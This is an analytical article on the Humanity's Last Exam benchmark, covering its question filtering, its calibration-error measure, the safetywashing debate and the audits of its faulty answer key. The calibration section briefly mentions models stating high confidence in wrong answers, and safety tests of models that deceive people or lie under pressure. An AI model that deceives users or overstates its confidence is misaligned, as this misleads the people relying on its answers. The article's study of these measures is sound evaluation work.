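# Whether saturating Humanity's Last Exam would mean anything for AGI or AI risk

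## 2024 to January 2025: how the exam was built and what its makers claimed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Two San Francisco organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released the first version in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, on subjects from category theory to bird anatomy. The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, and those models scored below 10% on the finished exam. Scores have climbed steeply since, and people disagree about what a near-perfect score would mean. Some would take it as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, or as a warning of danger. Others would conclude only that the test was no longer useful.

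A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text. They run each model on all the tasks and compare the shares the models get right. A benchmark is useful only while these scores are spread out. Researchers call it saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. The gaps between those models then shrink to a handful of questions, and luck or a faulty answer key can explain a gap as well as ability can.

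By 2024, leading models had saturated Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects, with scores above 90%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on the history of such tests. A difference between 91% and 92% was little help in judging which model was better, and no help in judging how well either would do on harder material.

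Dan Hendrycks, who had created MMLU, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he got the idea for a harder exam after a conversation with Elon Musk, whose company xAI he advises. Musk had looked at the MMLU questions, called them "undergrad level" and asked for things "a world-class expert could do". Hendrycks also advised Scale AI, which sells data and tools to companies and governments that build AI systems.

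Hendrycks did not expect the new exam to stay hard for long. In Scale AI's launch announcement, he recalled MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021. The best model at the time scored under 10%, and three years later scores had passed 90%.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The makers first described their method in a preprint, *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A year later, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), they described it again in a *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

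The organisers offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author. One economist who did so recalls in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers let anyone submit, and that the paper ended up with just over 1,000 authors. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries.

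Every question had to be closed-ended, with one short, known answer that a program could mark. Questions were either exact-match, where the model has to produce the answer itself, or multiple-choice with at least five options. They had to be original and hard to look up, and contributors had to attach a worked solution. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion, and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Excluding weapons questions limits what the score can show about danger, because those questions are the closest to catastrophic misuse.

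Next came the filter. Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform put it to a panel of models. For questions with an image the panel was GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. For text-only questions it also included two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. An exact-match question had to defeat every model on the panel. A multiple-choice question had to defeat all but one, since a model can hit the right option by luck. (The main text of the *Nature* article words the multiple-choice rule differently: the models had on average to do worse than random guessing. One success among four models is 25%, which is better than chance on a question with five options, so the two wordings do not quite agree.)

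This way of choosing questions is called adversarial filtering. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. In its announcement, Scale AI referred to 70,000 "trial questions", but the number of distinct questions was probably lower, because the rules encouraged contributors to rework a question, for instance by adding answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Presumably some then tried again.

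Human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field reviewed each of the 13,000 questions one to three times and helped contributors sharpen them, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the questions for the exam. Phan and colleagues disclose that reviewers at this stage did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so some official answers could be wrong.

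The January 2025 release had 3,000 public questions. The organisers then paid the public to report serious errors, under a scheme that closed in March 2025. They also looked for questions that a web search could answer by running models with and without search tools. They identified the questions that a model got right only with search, and removed by hand those whose answers were easy to find. Model scores barely changed as a result. The public set now has 2,500 questions.

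The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a developer has tuned a model to the published ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the answers, or something close to them. Anyone can download the 2,500 public questions, and the launch announcement mentioned holding back only a small subset, so Texas A&M University (2026) is wrong to describe most of the exam as hidden in its article about one of its contributors.

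### What the questions ask

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4%, and "other" subjects for 9%. About 14% of the questions need an image as well as text, and 24% are multiple-choice. The makers call the exam's coverage "broad", which is fair given the number of subjects (over a hundred) but less fair given how unevenly the questions are divided among them. A model that became excellent at mathematics and nothing else could still score around 40%.

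One of the published sample questions, from computer science, describes a random process on a graph, which is a network of points joined by edges. The process starts at one edge. At each step it keeps one end of the edge, chosen by coin toss, and replaces the other with a random neighbour of the end it kept. Test-takers must say for which of five classes of graph this process always settles into visiting every edge, in both directions, equally often.

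The question can be answered from the definitions alone, without having seen it before. Each step is as likely as its reverse, so a uniform distribution over the states is always stationary, but the process may not be able to reach every state. On a disconnected graph, it never leaves the piece where it began. On a bipartite graph, whose points form two groups with edges only between the groups, the first end always stays in the same group, so the process never reaches any edge in the opposite direction. That leaves the graphs that are connected and not bipartite.

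Hummingbirds have a small paired bone embedded in the tissue near the tail, and the other sample question asks how many paired tendons that bone supports. A solver cannot derive the number from first principles. They must have dissected the bird or read the work of someone who has, or else guess. The preprint acknowledges that some questions test "highly specific topics", and its examples include trivia and local customs.

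A high total score therefore reflects at least two abilities, deriving answers and recalling a wide range of specialist knowledge, in unknown proportions.

### Why the first scores were low, and why they were not zero

Adversarial filtering lowers the scores of the models used for the filtering. The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design", but it is harder to judge how much the filter lowered them.

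Suppose contributors offer 1,000 candidate questions. One model can never solve 500 of them, and it solves each of the other 500 on 30% of attempts, because models answer with some randomness. On the whole pool it would score 15%. The model tries every question once, and the exam's makers throw out the ones it solves. It solves about 150, which leaves the 500 it can never solve and 350 it could have solved but happened to miss. If the same model, unchanged, tries those 850 questions again, it solves 30% of the 350, or 105 questions, and scores 12.4%.

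A filter of four such models keeps a question only if all four miss it. If each model independently has a 30% chance of solving each of the same 500 questions, about 24% of those questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) survive. The exam then has about 620 questions, about 120 solvable and 500 impossible, and each model scores 5.8% on it when tested again.

So the models used to filter an exam score above zero on it through noise alone, though well below their score on the unfiltered pool. Later models' first gains could also come from greater reliability alone. A successor that solved those 120 questions every time, and still none of the other 500, would score 19% without solving any question the earlier models never solved. The makers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. They chose not to filter repeatedly until the score reached zero, and they acknowledge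 that the models' true floor on the exam is an open question.

Scores for the January 2025 models come in two versions because the makers retested some of the models on the cleaned question set and changed the grader from GPT-4o to o3-mini, another OpenAI model.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Preprint, 3,000 questions | *Nature*, 2,500 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | yes | 3.3% | 2.7% |
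| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.8% | not listed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.2% | not listed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | no | 9.4% | 8.5% |

The three models outside the filter did about as badly as the ones inside it. If the filter had mainly removed whatever its own members happened to know, outsiders of similar strength should have come out clearly ahead. Three models are a thin sample, and DeepSeek-R1 skipped the image questions. Still, the likelier reading is that the exam was hard for that whole generation, and not merely rigged against its examiners. (The models also gave most of their wrong answers with great confidence.)

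### The word "last"

People argued more about the exam's name than its method. A working title was apparently even more dramatic, something like "The Last Stand", according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki entry *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

Phan and colleagues meant "last" fairly literally. Their abstract presents HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Their closing discussion is more careful, saying that HLE may be the last academic exam anyone needs to give to models but is "far from the last benchmark for AI". This argument has some merit, because if a model can answer nearly every question with a short, checkable answer that a thousand specialists can devise, another exam of the same type will not reveal much, and testers will need other kinds of task.

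The *Nature* version of January 2026 dropped most of the claims to finality. Its title became *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the old name appears only as what the initials once stood for. In the abstract, "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" became "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". The sentence about the last academic exam was removed. The makers now say they want to hasten the move to more dynamic and open-ended tests, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep updating with new questions. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity’s Last Exam in Nature*, the economist who had contributed a question noted the "more generic" title with some surprise. He had not known that a *Nature* paper was coming.

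Others defended the original name. The Brussels university VUB called it "anything but an exaggeration", arguing that the world was running out of tests that models had not nearly mastered. Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* repeats a narrower defence from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that this will very likely be the last general-knowledge benchmark that people both write and score, since anything harder would need AI to write the questions. A model was already scoring the exam, so the part about scoring was out of date when the claim was made. The part about writing questions is a forecast, and the makers' experience gives it little support so far. After the release they reopened submissions, received thousands more, and used them to assemble a second private set of similar difficulty.

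### What a high score would mean

The makers claimed less for the exam than its title suggests, and these claims hardly changed between the two versions. They write that a high score would show that a model performs at expert level on closed-ended questions with checkable answers and knows science up to the frontier. They add that a high score alone would not indicate AGI or an ability to do research independently, because HLE sets structured academic problems and does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

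The "expert-level" part of that claim needs some care, because it rests on who wrote the questions. The makers do not report giving the exam to any group of people, and no single person could do well across a hundred subjects. Models are therefore compared with a different specialist on each question, the one who chose it.

Press coverage in January 2025 often omitted the preprint's limit on what the exam measures. eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity’s Ultimate Intelligence Test?* (2025) presented the exam as a test of human-like reasoning and creativity, although the preprint lists creative problem-solving among the abilities the exam does not test. Scale AI had encouraged this kind of reading in its announcement, where its research director, Summer Yue, called the exam "what might be the ultimate test".

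Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article, syndicated in The Star as *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), presented the exam as a new reason to be nervous, on the grounds that some of the smartest people alive were struggling to write tests that AI could not pass. According to the standfirst, which NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve* reproduces, the exam's creators think people may soon be unable to write hard enough tests. The filter's record for late 2024 is less dramatic, since nearly one attempt in five produced a question that beat the panel. The warning to "look out" also depends on whether an AI that can answer hard questions can do harm, which the exam does not measure.

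One of the clearest objections came from a contributor to the exam, Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told the *New York Times* that there is "a big gulf" between taking an exam and being a practising researcher. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* quotes him as adding that even an AI that can answer these questions might not be ready to help in research, which is less structured. The exam's makers described the same limit less plainly. His claim can be tested by checking whether models that score well on HLE are also useful in research, but this wasn't yet possible in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10%.

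In the same article, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, argued that academic questions are easy to write and mark, while the abilities that matter most are hard to test. He would rather know how well a model could do an intern's job. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the exam's title. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that no static test captures humanity's essence, which lies in the ability to evolve and to take on questions that nobody could previously have imagined. His argument counts against calling any exam humanity's last, but it is a weaker objection to HLE as a measure of what models know. The makers concede most of his argument by scaling back their claims in *Nature*.

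University of Sydney (2026) includes a broader version of the complaint, that people have intelligence before language, whereas a language model has nothing beneath the language. If that is right, it counts equally against every written test, so it is no particular reason to discount Humanity's Last Exam.

Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M, a contributor to the exam, defended it in February 2026 on grounds that most of these critics could accept. He said it is a way to find out where AI systems are strong and where they struggle, not a race against AI. He also called it one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and "human intelligence". That is a broader claim than the makers make, since they speak only of closed-ended academic questions.

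## 2025: confident wrong answers and the calibration error

OpenAI's o1 got 8% of the exam right, but its average confidence in its answers was 93%. The exam's makers report this mismatch alongside accuracy as the calibration error, which the Center for AI Safety now counts towards a public rating of how risky each model is. Calibration error is easy to misread, partly because it tends to fall as models get more answers right, whether or not their confidence has become more informative.

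### How the makers calculate it

Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, judges the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one, and copies out the confidence. Under the instructions printed in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the judge records 100% if a response contains no confidence, so a model that leaves it out is treated as fully confident even when its answer is wrong.

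A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training image classifiers, compares this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten occasions, it should rain on seven of them. HLE uses that paper's measure, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error.

The method sorts a model's answers by confidence and cuts the sorted list into groups. *PixMix* specifies adaptive groups, which hold roughly equal numbers of answers, instead of fixed bands such as 80% to 90%. Two later benchmarks use the same kind of grouping, *AssertBench* (2025) with 50 answers to a group and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) with a setting of 40. The error is then

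RMS calibration error = √( Σ (share of answers in the group) × (accuracy in the group − mean confidence in the group)² )

where Σ means adding up over all the groups.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 80 of its answers and 50% to the other 20, and it gets 10% right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.8 and 0.4. Squaring each gap and weighting it by the group's share of the answers gives 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.544. The square root is about 0.74, so the calibration error is about 74%.

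Chance adds a little to every calibration error score. With answers in groups of 50, a perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time would still show an error of about 7%.

Some of the published calibration errors also seem slightly too low. By the formula, the error can never be less than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Scale AI, lists both. For o1 the gap is 85 points and the error is 83, and the errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also two or three points too low. That would happen if the code left the most confident group out of the sum. Differences of a few points between models should therefore carry little weight.

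### The published figures

The table gives the *Nature* article's figures, with o3 added from Han and colleagues. As a rough guide to what each error means, the last column shows the single confidence level that would produce the same error if the model gave it for every answer.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent flat confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
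| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | no | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| o3 | no | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

Gemini's calibration error fell from 88% to 72% between the two versions. Judging by the last column, Gemini was as confident as before, and the whole drop seems to have come from more correct answers.

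Phan and colleagues stress calibration error because they connect it with hallucination, which means presenting false statements as fact. Their preprint called the errors "indicative of hallucination". The caption in *Nature* omits those words, but the exam's leaderboard, where they post new results, still describes the first models' errors as strong evidence of hallucination.

They also regard calibration as part of safety. *PixMix* listed it among its "safety measures" in 2021. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard with a Risk Index, which averages scores from six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One of the six tests measures miscalibration on HLE. The others cover behaviors such as answering dangerous virology questions and deceiving people in text-based games.

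### The filter and the answer key

Some of the overconfidence could come from the way the organisers chose the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 800 are right. A filter that keeps only the model's failures leaves 200 questions. The model still gives 80% confidence on those but gets almost none of them right, so its calibration error is now close to 80%, even though the model hasn't changed.

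This effect may have been large for the models in the filter. Fewer than one in five attempted questions got past them, so their high confidence may have been much better justified on the whole pool than on the questions that became the exam.

Later models were not used to filter the questions, so the filter could not select for their particular mistakes. It could still select questions that mislead language models in general, since these models are trained on much of the same text. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had nearly the same accuracy on the exam, with calibration errors of 72% and 34%, and the filter poorly explains such a large difference.

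A comparison with easy questions also counts against the filter as a full explanation. Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems that models have saturated. The average confidence of o3-mini, which was not in the filter, was 100% there and 96% on the text-only part of HLE. Its accuracy was 96% on the first and 13% on the second. HLE questions look hard as well as being hard, and o3-mini's confidence barely registered the difference. (o4-mini did somewhat better, going from 99% to 77%.)

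Wrong official answers inflate the calibration error too. If 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that was always right and always 100% confident would be marked correct on 85% of questions, and its calibration error would be 15%.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, shows how much faulty questions raised models' measured calibration error. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63% to 28%. Over the whole exam, it fell from 45% to 36%, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 56% to 46%, and Grok-4.1's from 73% to 63%. Faulty questions therefore accounted for nine or ten points of each model's error on the whole exam, and most of the overconfidence remained.

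### A perfect score for saying 10% every time

A model that gives 10% confidence to every answer, and gets 10% of them right, has a calibration error of zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. This is more basic than the problems with the filter and the answer key, because better questions would not fix it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always gave 0% confidence would have no calibration error despite hallucinating on every question, while a model that was always right and gave 0% confidence would have an error of 100% without hallucinating. The makers' inference from calibration error to hallucination is therefore loose. It was reasonable for o1, which gave high confidence to wrong answers, but a lower error would not show that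 a model had stopped hallucinating.

On an exam where models mostly fail, a model can reduce its calibration error just by giving lower confidences, and the low error of o3 is an example. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error. The error for o3 was 34% with its own confidences and 36% with the random numbers, a negligible difference. Its own confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and its high-confidence answers were not clearly more accurate than its low-confidence ones.

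Researchers can also lower the calibration error deliberately. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a web table of published results, lists a January 2026 method called HTC that reduced a measure closely related to the RMS error from 0.66, for confidence stated in words, to 0.03. But the new confidences were hardly any more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, where 0.5 is a coin toss.

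### "Safetywashing" and the leaderboard of 2026

The reason for choosing this measure goes back to *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for safety tests that do not simply improve as models become more capable. If a test does, a company can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. Several of the group, including Dan Hendrycks, went on to make HLE.

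On MMLU, they found that chat models' accuracy had only a 20% correlation with RMS calibration error but a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, a common alternative that averages the squared gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome. They recommended the RMS measure.

The Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error plus a second part, called refinement, which is small when each confidence level contains nearly all right answers or nearly all wrong ones. For the model that says 10% every time, the calibration part is 0 and the refinement part is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If another model with the same accuracy gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones, both parts would be 0. The two models therefore have the same RMS calibration error. Leaving out refinement weakens the link with accuracy, as Ren and colleagues wanted, but it also removes the credit for telling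 right answers from wrong ones.

The link between calibration and accuracy, weak elsewhere, is strong on HLE. In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues listed accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the models' rankings by accuracy and by low calibration error was about 86%. Ren and colleagues count a correlation as low only if it is under 40%.

Much of this is arithmetic. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error falls as its accuracy rises. Google's models look close to this pattern. In February 2026 the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50%, which is what it would score if it stated 96% confidence in every answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a tenth of the accuracy, and its equivalent confidence was 93%.

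Some models' calibration has improved by more than the arithmetic requires. In August 2025 the lowest calibration error that Phan and colleagues listed was o3's 34%, and by November 2026 the lowest was 20%, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. The next model down had almost the same accuracy but an error of 51%, so accuracy alone does not determine how confident a model will be. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found the same on its own questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of 15 models but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score.

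As HLE approaches saturation, the calibration error will stop distinguishing careful models from overconfident ones. This has already happened on GSM8K, where o1 gave 100% confidence to most of its answers and got 96% right. Its calibration error there was 4%, compared with 83% on HLE.

The Risk Index has the same problem. Suppose the dashboard uses the calibration error without adjustment, and a model always gives 97% confidence. If its accuracy on HLE rises from 25% to 95%, its calibration error falls from 72% to 2%, and its Risk Index falls by nearly 12 points. The model would look safer only because it knew more, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

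### Calibration, guessing and safety

Good calibration would still help people decide which answers to check. Someone using a model for a diagnosis or an engineering calculation could check the answers marked 55% and spend less time on those marked 99%, provided that the numbers separate good answers from bad. That would reduce accidents caused by misplaced trust. But good calibration would be very little evidence that a model won't deliberately deceive people or help with weapons, since a model can accurately judge its chances of being right and still do harm. The Center for AI Safety uses other tests in its index for those dangers, including one of how easily a model lies under pressure.

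Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. When Han and colleagues asked models to explain their confidence, o3's calibration error on GSM8K dropped from 24% to 9%, even though o3 never gave the explanation.

Another approach is to let a model decline to answer and see whether it does. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes one such test, AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open-answer questions. The firm, which tests models independently, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, which it calls the hallucination rate. HLE asks for an answer every time, so a model that doesn't know can only show this by giving a low confidence. Rising accuracy can also lower the calibration error by arithmetic alone, but it doesn't do the same to the hallucination rate, because a model that always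 guesses has a rate of 100% however many questions it gets right. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, but the firm scores accuracy separately and gives it twice the weight in its overall index.

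## July 2025 to autumn 2026: audits of the answers and the dispute over trivia

HLE's official answers came from the people who wrote the questions, and reviewers did not always check them in full. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The exam's makers and a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba have also published audits. The audits' estimates of the error rate differ, and the true rate limits how high a model can score by answering correctly.

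### The rarest noble gas

FutureHouse began checking the exam because its staff found some questions puzzling. They used a search agent and human experts to compare the official answers and explanations for 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the literature. For 29% of the questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, they found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the answer. (A 95% margin of error for 321 questions would normally be about 5 points, so theirs looks a little narrow.) The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse then published a smaller set of vetted questions.

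Chemistry and biology together make up 18% of the exam. If 29% of those answers were wrong and all the other answers on the exam were right, the errors would lower a perfect model's overall score by about 5 points.

One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. Noble gases are the unreactive elements in the last column of the periodic table, such as helium and neon. A chemist would normally answer radon, the scarcest in nature. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made in 2002.

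That answer has several problems. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of oganesson, and each lasts around a thousandth of a second, so for practically all of 2002 the Earth contained none. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some think it too reactive to count as noble. Geochemists leave it out when they list the noble gases in terrestrial matter, including in work published in 2002. These are good reasons to answer radon, but a model that did so would be marked wrong. FutureHouse called questions of this kind "gotchas" and considered this one trivia rather than PhD-level research.

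### Why the filter concentrates errors

FutureHouse blamed the incentives for the wrong answers. Contributors earned money and co-authorship by writing questions that models failed, while reviewers did not have to check every answer in full. The filter counted any disagreement with the official answer as a failure, so a question with a wrong official answer was very likely to pass, even if the contributor had made an honest mistake.

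A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong official answers. The filter models solve 90% of the 970 sound questions, and removing those leaves 97. The models are marked wrong on the other 30, since a correct answer doesn't match the official one, so all 30 stay in. The exam now has 127 questions, and 24% of them have wrong official answers, compared with 3% of the submissions.

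The share of bad questions grows as models improve. If models solved 99% of the sound questions, only about 10 would remain alongside the 30 bad ones, and three-quarters of the answer key would be wrong. So anyone who builds a harder exam by the same method will need to check the answers much more carefully.

The finished exam could have a serious problem with wrong answers even if HLE's contributors were not careless. About 19% of logged attempts passed the filter. If 15% of those questions had wrong answers, they would make up less than 3% of all attempts, ignoring the later rounds of review.

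### The makers' reply

By September 2025, the makers had revised their preprint in response, and their reply also appears in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They describe two audits from before the release, in each of which students from leading American universities solved 200 questions in full. When the students flagged an error, the organisers, the auditors and the question's author discussed it until they agreed.

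After the first audit, the organisers looked for other questions with similar faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised them. The second audit used a new sample of 200 questions and found an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This rate is the share of sampled questions on which reviewers rejected the official answer or the question itself.

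A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to reject a question, the rate would be 25%. The makers consider that rule and its result close to FutureHouse's. The counting rule could therefore explain about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the review's 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

The makers have a reasonable case for using several reviewers. In some disputes, confirming the answer required a decades-old paper or a basic concept that only one reviewer knew of. But their process also gave a say to the question's author, who has an interest in defending the question, and this may have lowered the rate.

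They also defend answers that nobody can look up. HLE includes questions based on contributors' own experiments to test knowledge beyond what is on the internet, and outside reviewers often can't verify the answers. This defence is a good reply to the complaint that an answer has no published support, but a weaker one to FutureHouse's main finding, that published work contradicts some answers. The defence also fits badly with the makers' own rule that experts in the field must accept the answer. A model has to work out or guess any result that a laboratory never published.

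Another defence is that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. One of FutureHouse's examples asks which foods scientists have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the official answer is nectar. Three of the other foods come from New Zealand species, and the question's author explains that snakeflies have never lived there. A test-taker who knew this would be left with nectar or fungus, and nectar seems the better guess. But the question asks what scientists have recorded, and FutureHouse found no record of a snakefly eating nectar.

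The makers add that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks. Wrong official answers matter little while scores are low, because they take only a point or two from a model that scores 8%. But they could account for most of the marks lost by a model near the top of the scale.

### Alibaba's corrected edition

In February 2026 Alibaba researchers published *HLE-Verified*, a review of all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, AI models attempted the questions repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision, confirming 668 questions as they stood. Two separate teams of specialists then proposed fixes for the faulty questions that looked fixable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

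Only 27% of the exam got through unchanged, but many revisions changed only the written explanation, which plays no part in the marking. Their number can be estimated from the models' scores. The typical gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions should make up about 26% of the exam, or roughly 650. That leaves nearly 500 revisions, a little over two in five, that affected only the explanation.

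Which questions ended up in the uncertain group depended partly on who did the checking. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle disputes reliably. It marked most of the humanities and engineering questions that failed the first check as uncertain, and very few as definitely wrong.

The team tested eight models on the text-only questions. It reports gains of 7 to 10 points overall, and 30 to 40 points where the question or answer had been wrong. The table gives scores for seven of the eight models.

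| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
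| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

(Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error.)

The corrections raised every model's score but, apart from breaking that tie, left the ranking unchanged. The errors therefore did little harm to HLE as a way of ranking these models. They matter more for measuring how much of the exam the models still can't answer.

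After the corrections, the models also did better on the changed questions than on the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed questions right and, by the same estimate, about 40% of the others. One would expect this if many of the changed questions had passed the filter because their original answers were wrong rather than because the questions were hard.

But the gains may be inflated, because models were also used to make the corrections. A model answer that differed from the official one could prompt a new check, and some of the repairs came from models. If the experts leaned towards the models' answers, scores would rise whether or not the new answers were right. The experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

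Alibaba's team also checked whether models are less confident when a question is faulty. After the team repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence on them rose by about 2 to 11 points, while it barely changed over the whole exam. The team calls this association strong, but the shifts seem too small to identify individual faulty questions. This kind of test also wouldn't catch a wrong official answer, because correcting the answer doesn't change the question given to the model.

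### The noise ceiling

Even a perfectly knowledgeable model would lose marks where the official answer is wrong. The highest score it could expect is the exam's noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = (1 − e) + e × m

Here e is the share of questions with wrong official answers, and m is the share of those questions on which the model still gives the official answer. If all the disputed answers in the makers' audit are wrong and the model never matches one, e is 15.4%, m is zero and the ceiling is 84.6%. Given the audit's margin of error, the ceiling could be between about 80% and 90%.

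Models do sometimes match a wrong official answer. One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable once opened in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring staff to use an ampoule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. But a slide deck on a pharmacy regulator's website can give the impression that the answer is one hour, and AI research tools often reach the official answer that way. A perfectly knowledgeable model would not make this mistake, though it might guess which answer the examiner expected. If it matched 15% of the wrong answers, the ceiling would rise to about 87%.

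Disagreement about an answer also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, though in some disputes one side is plainly wrong. For example, Alibaba's team corrected a formula in algebraic geometry to n(n+1)/2 after calculations for small values of n showed that the official formula failed.

Other disputes depend on how one reads the question. One example involves speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for the main model to accept or reject piece by piece. The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. Alibaba's team changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the test might reasonably defend the original answer.

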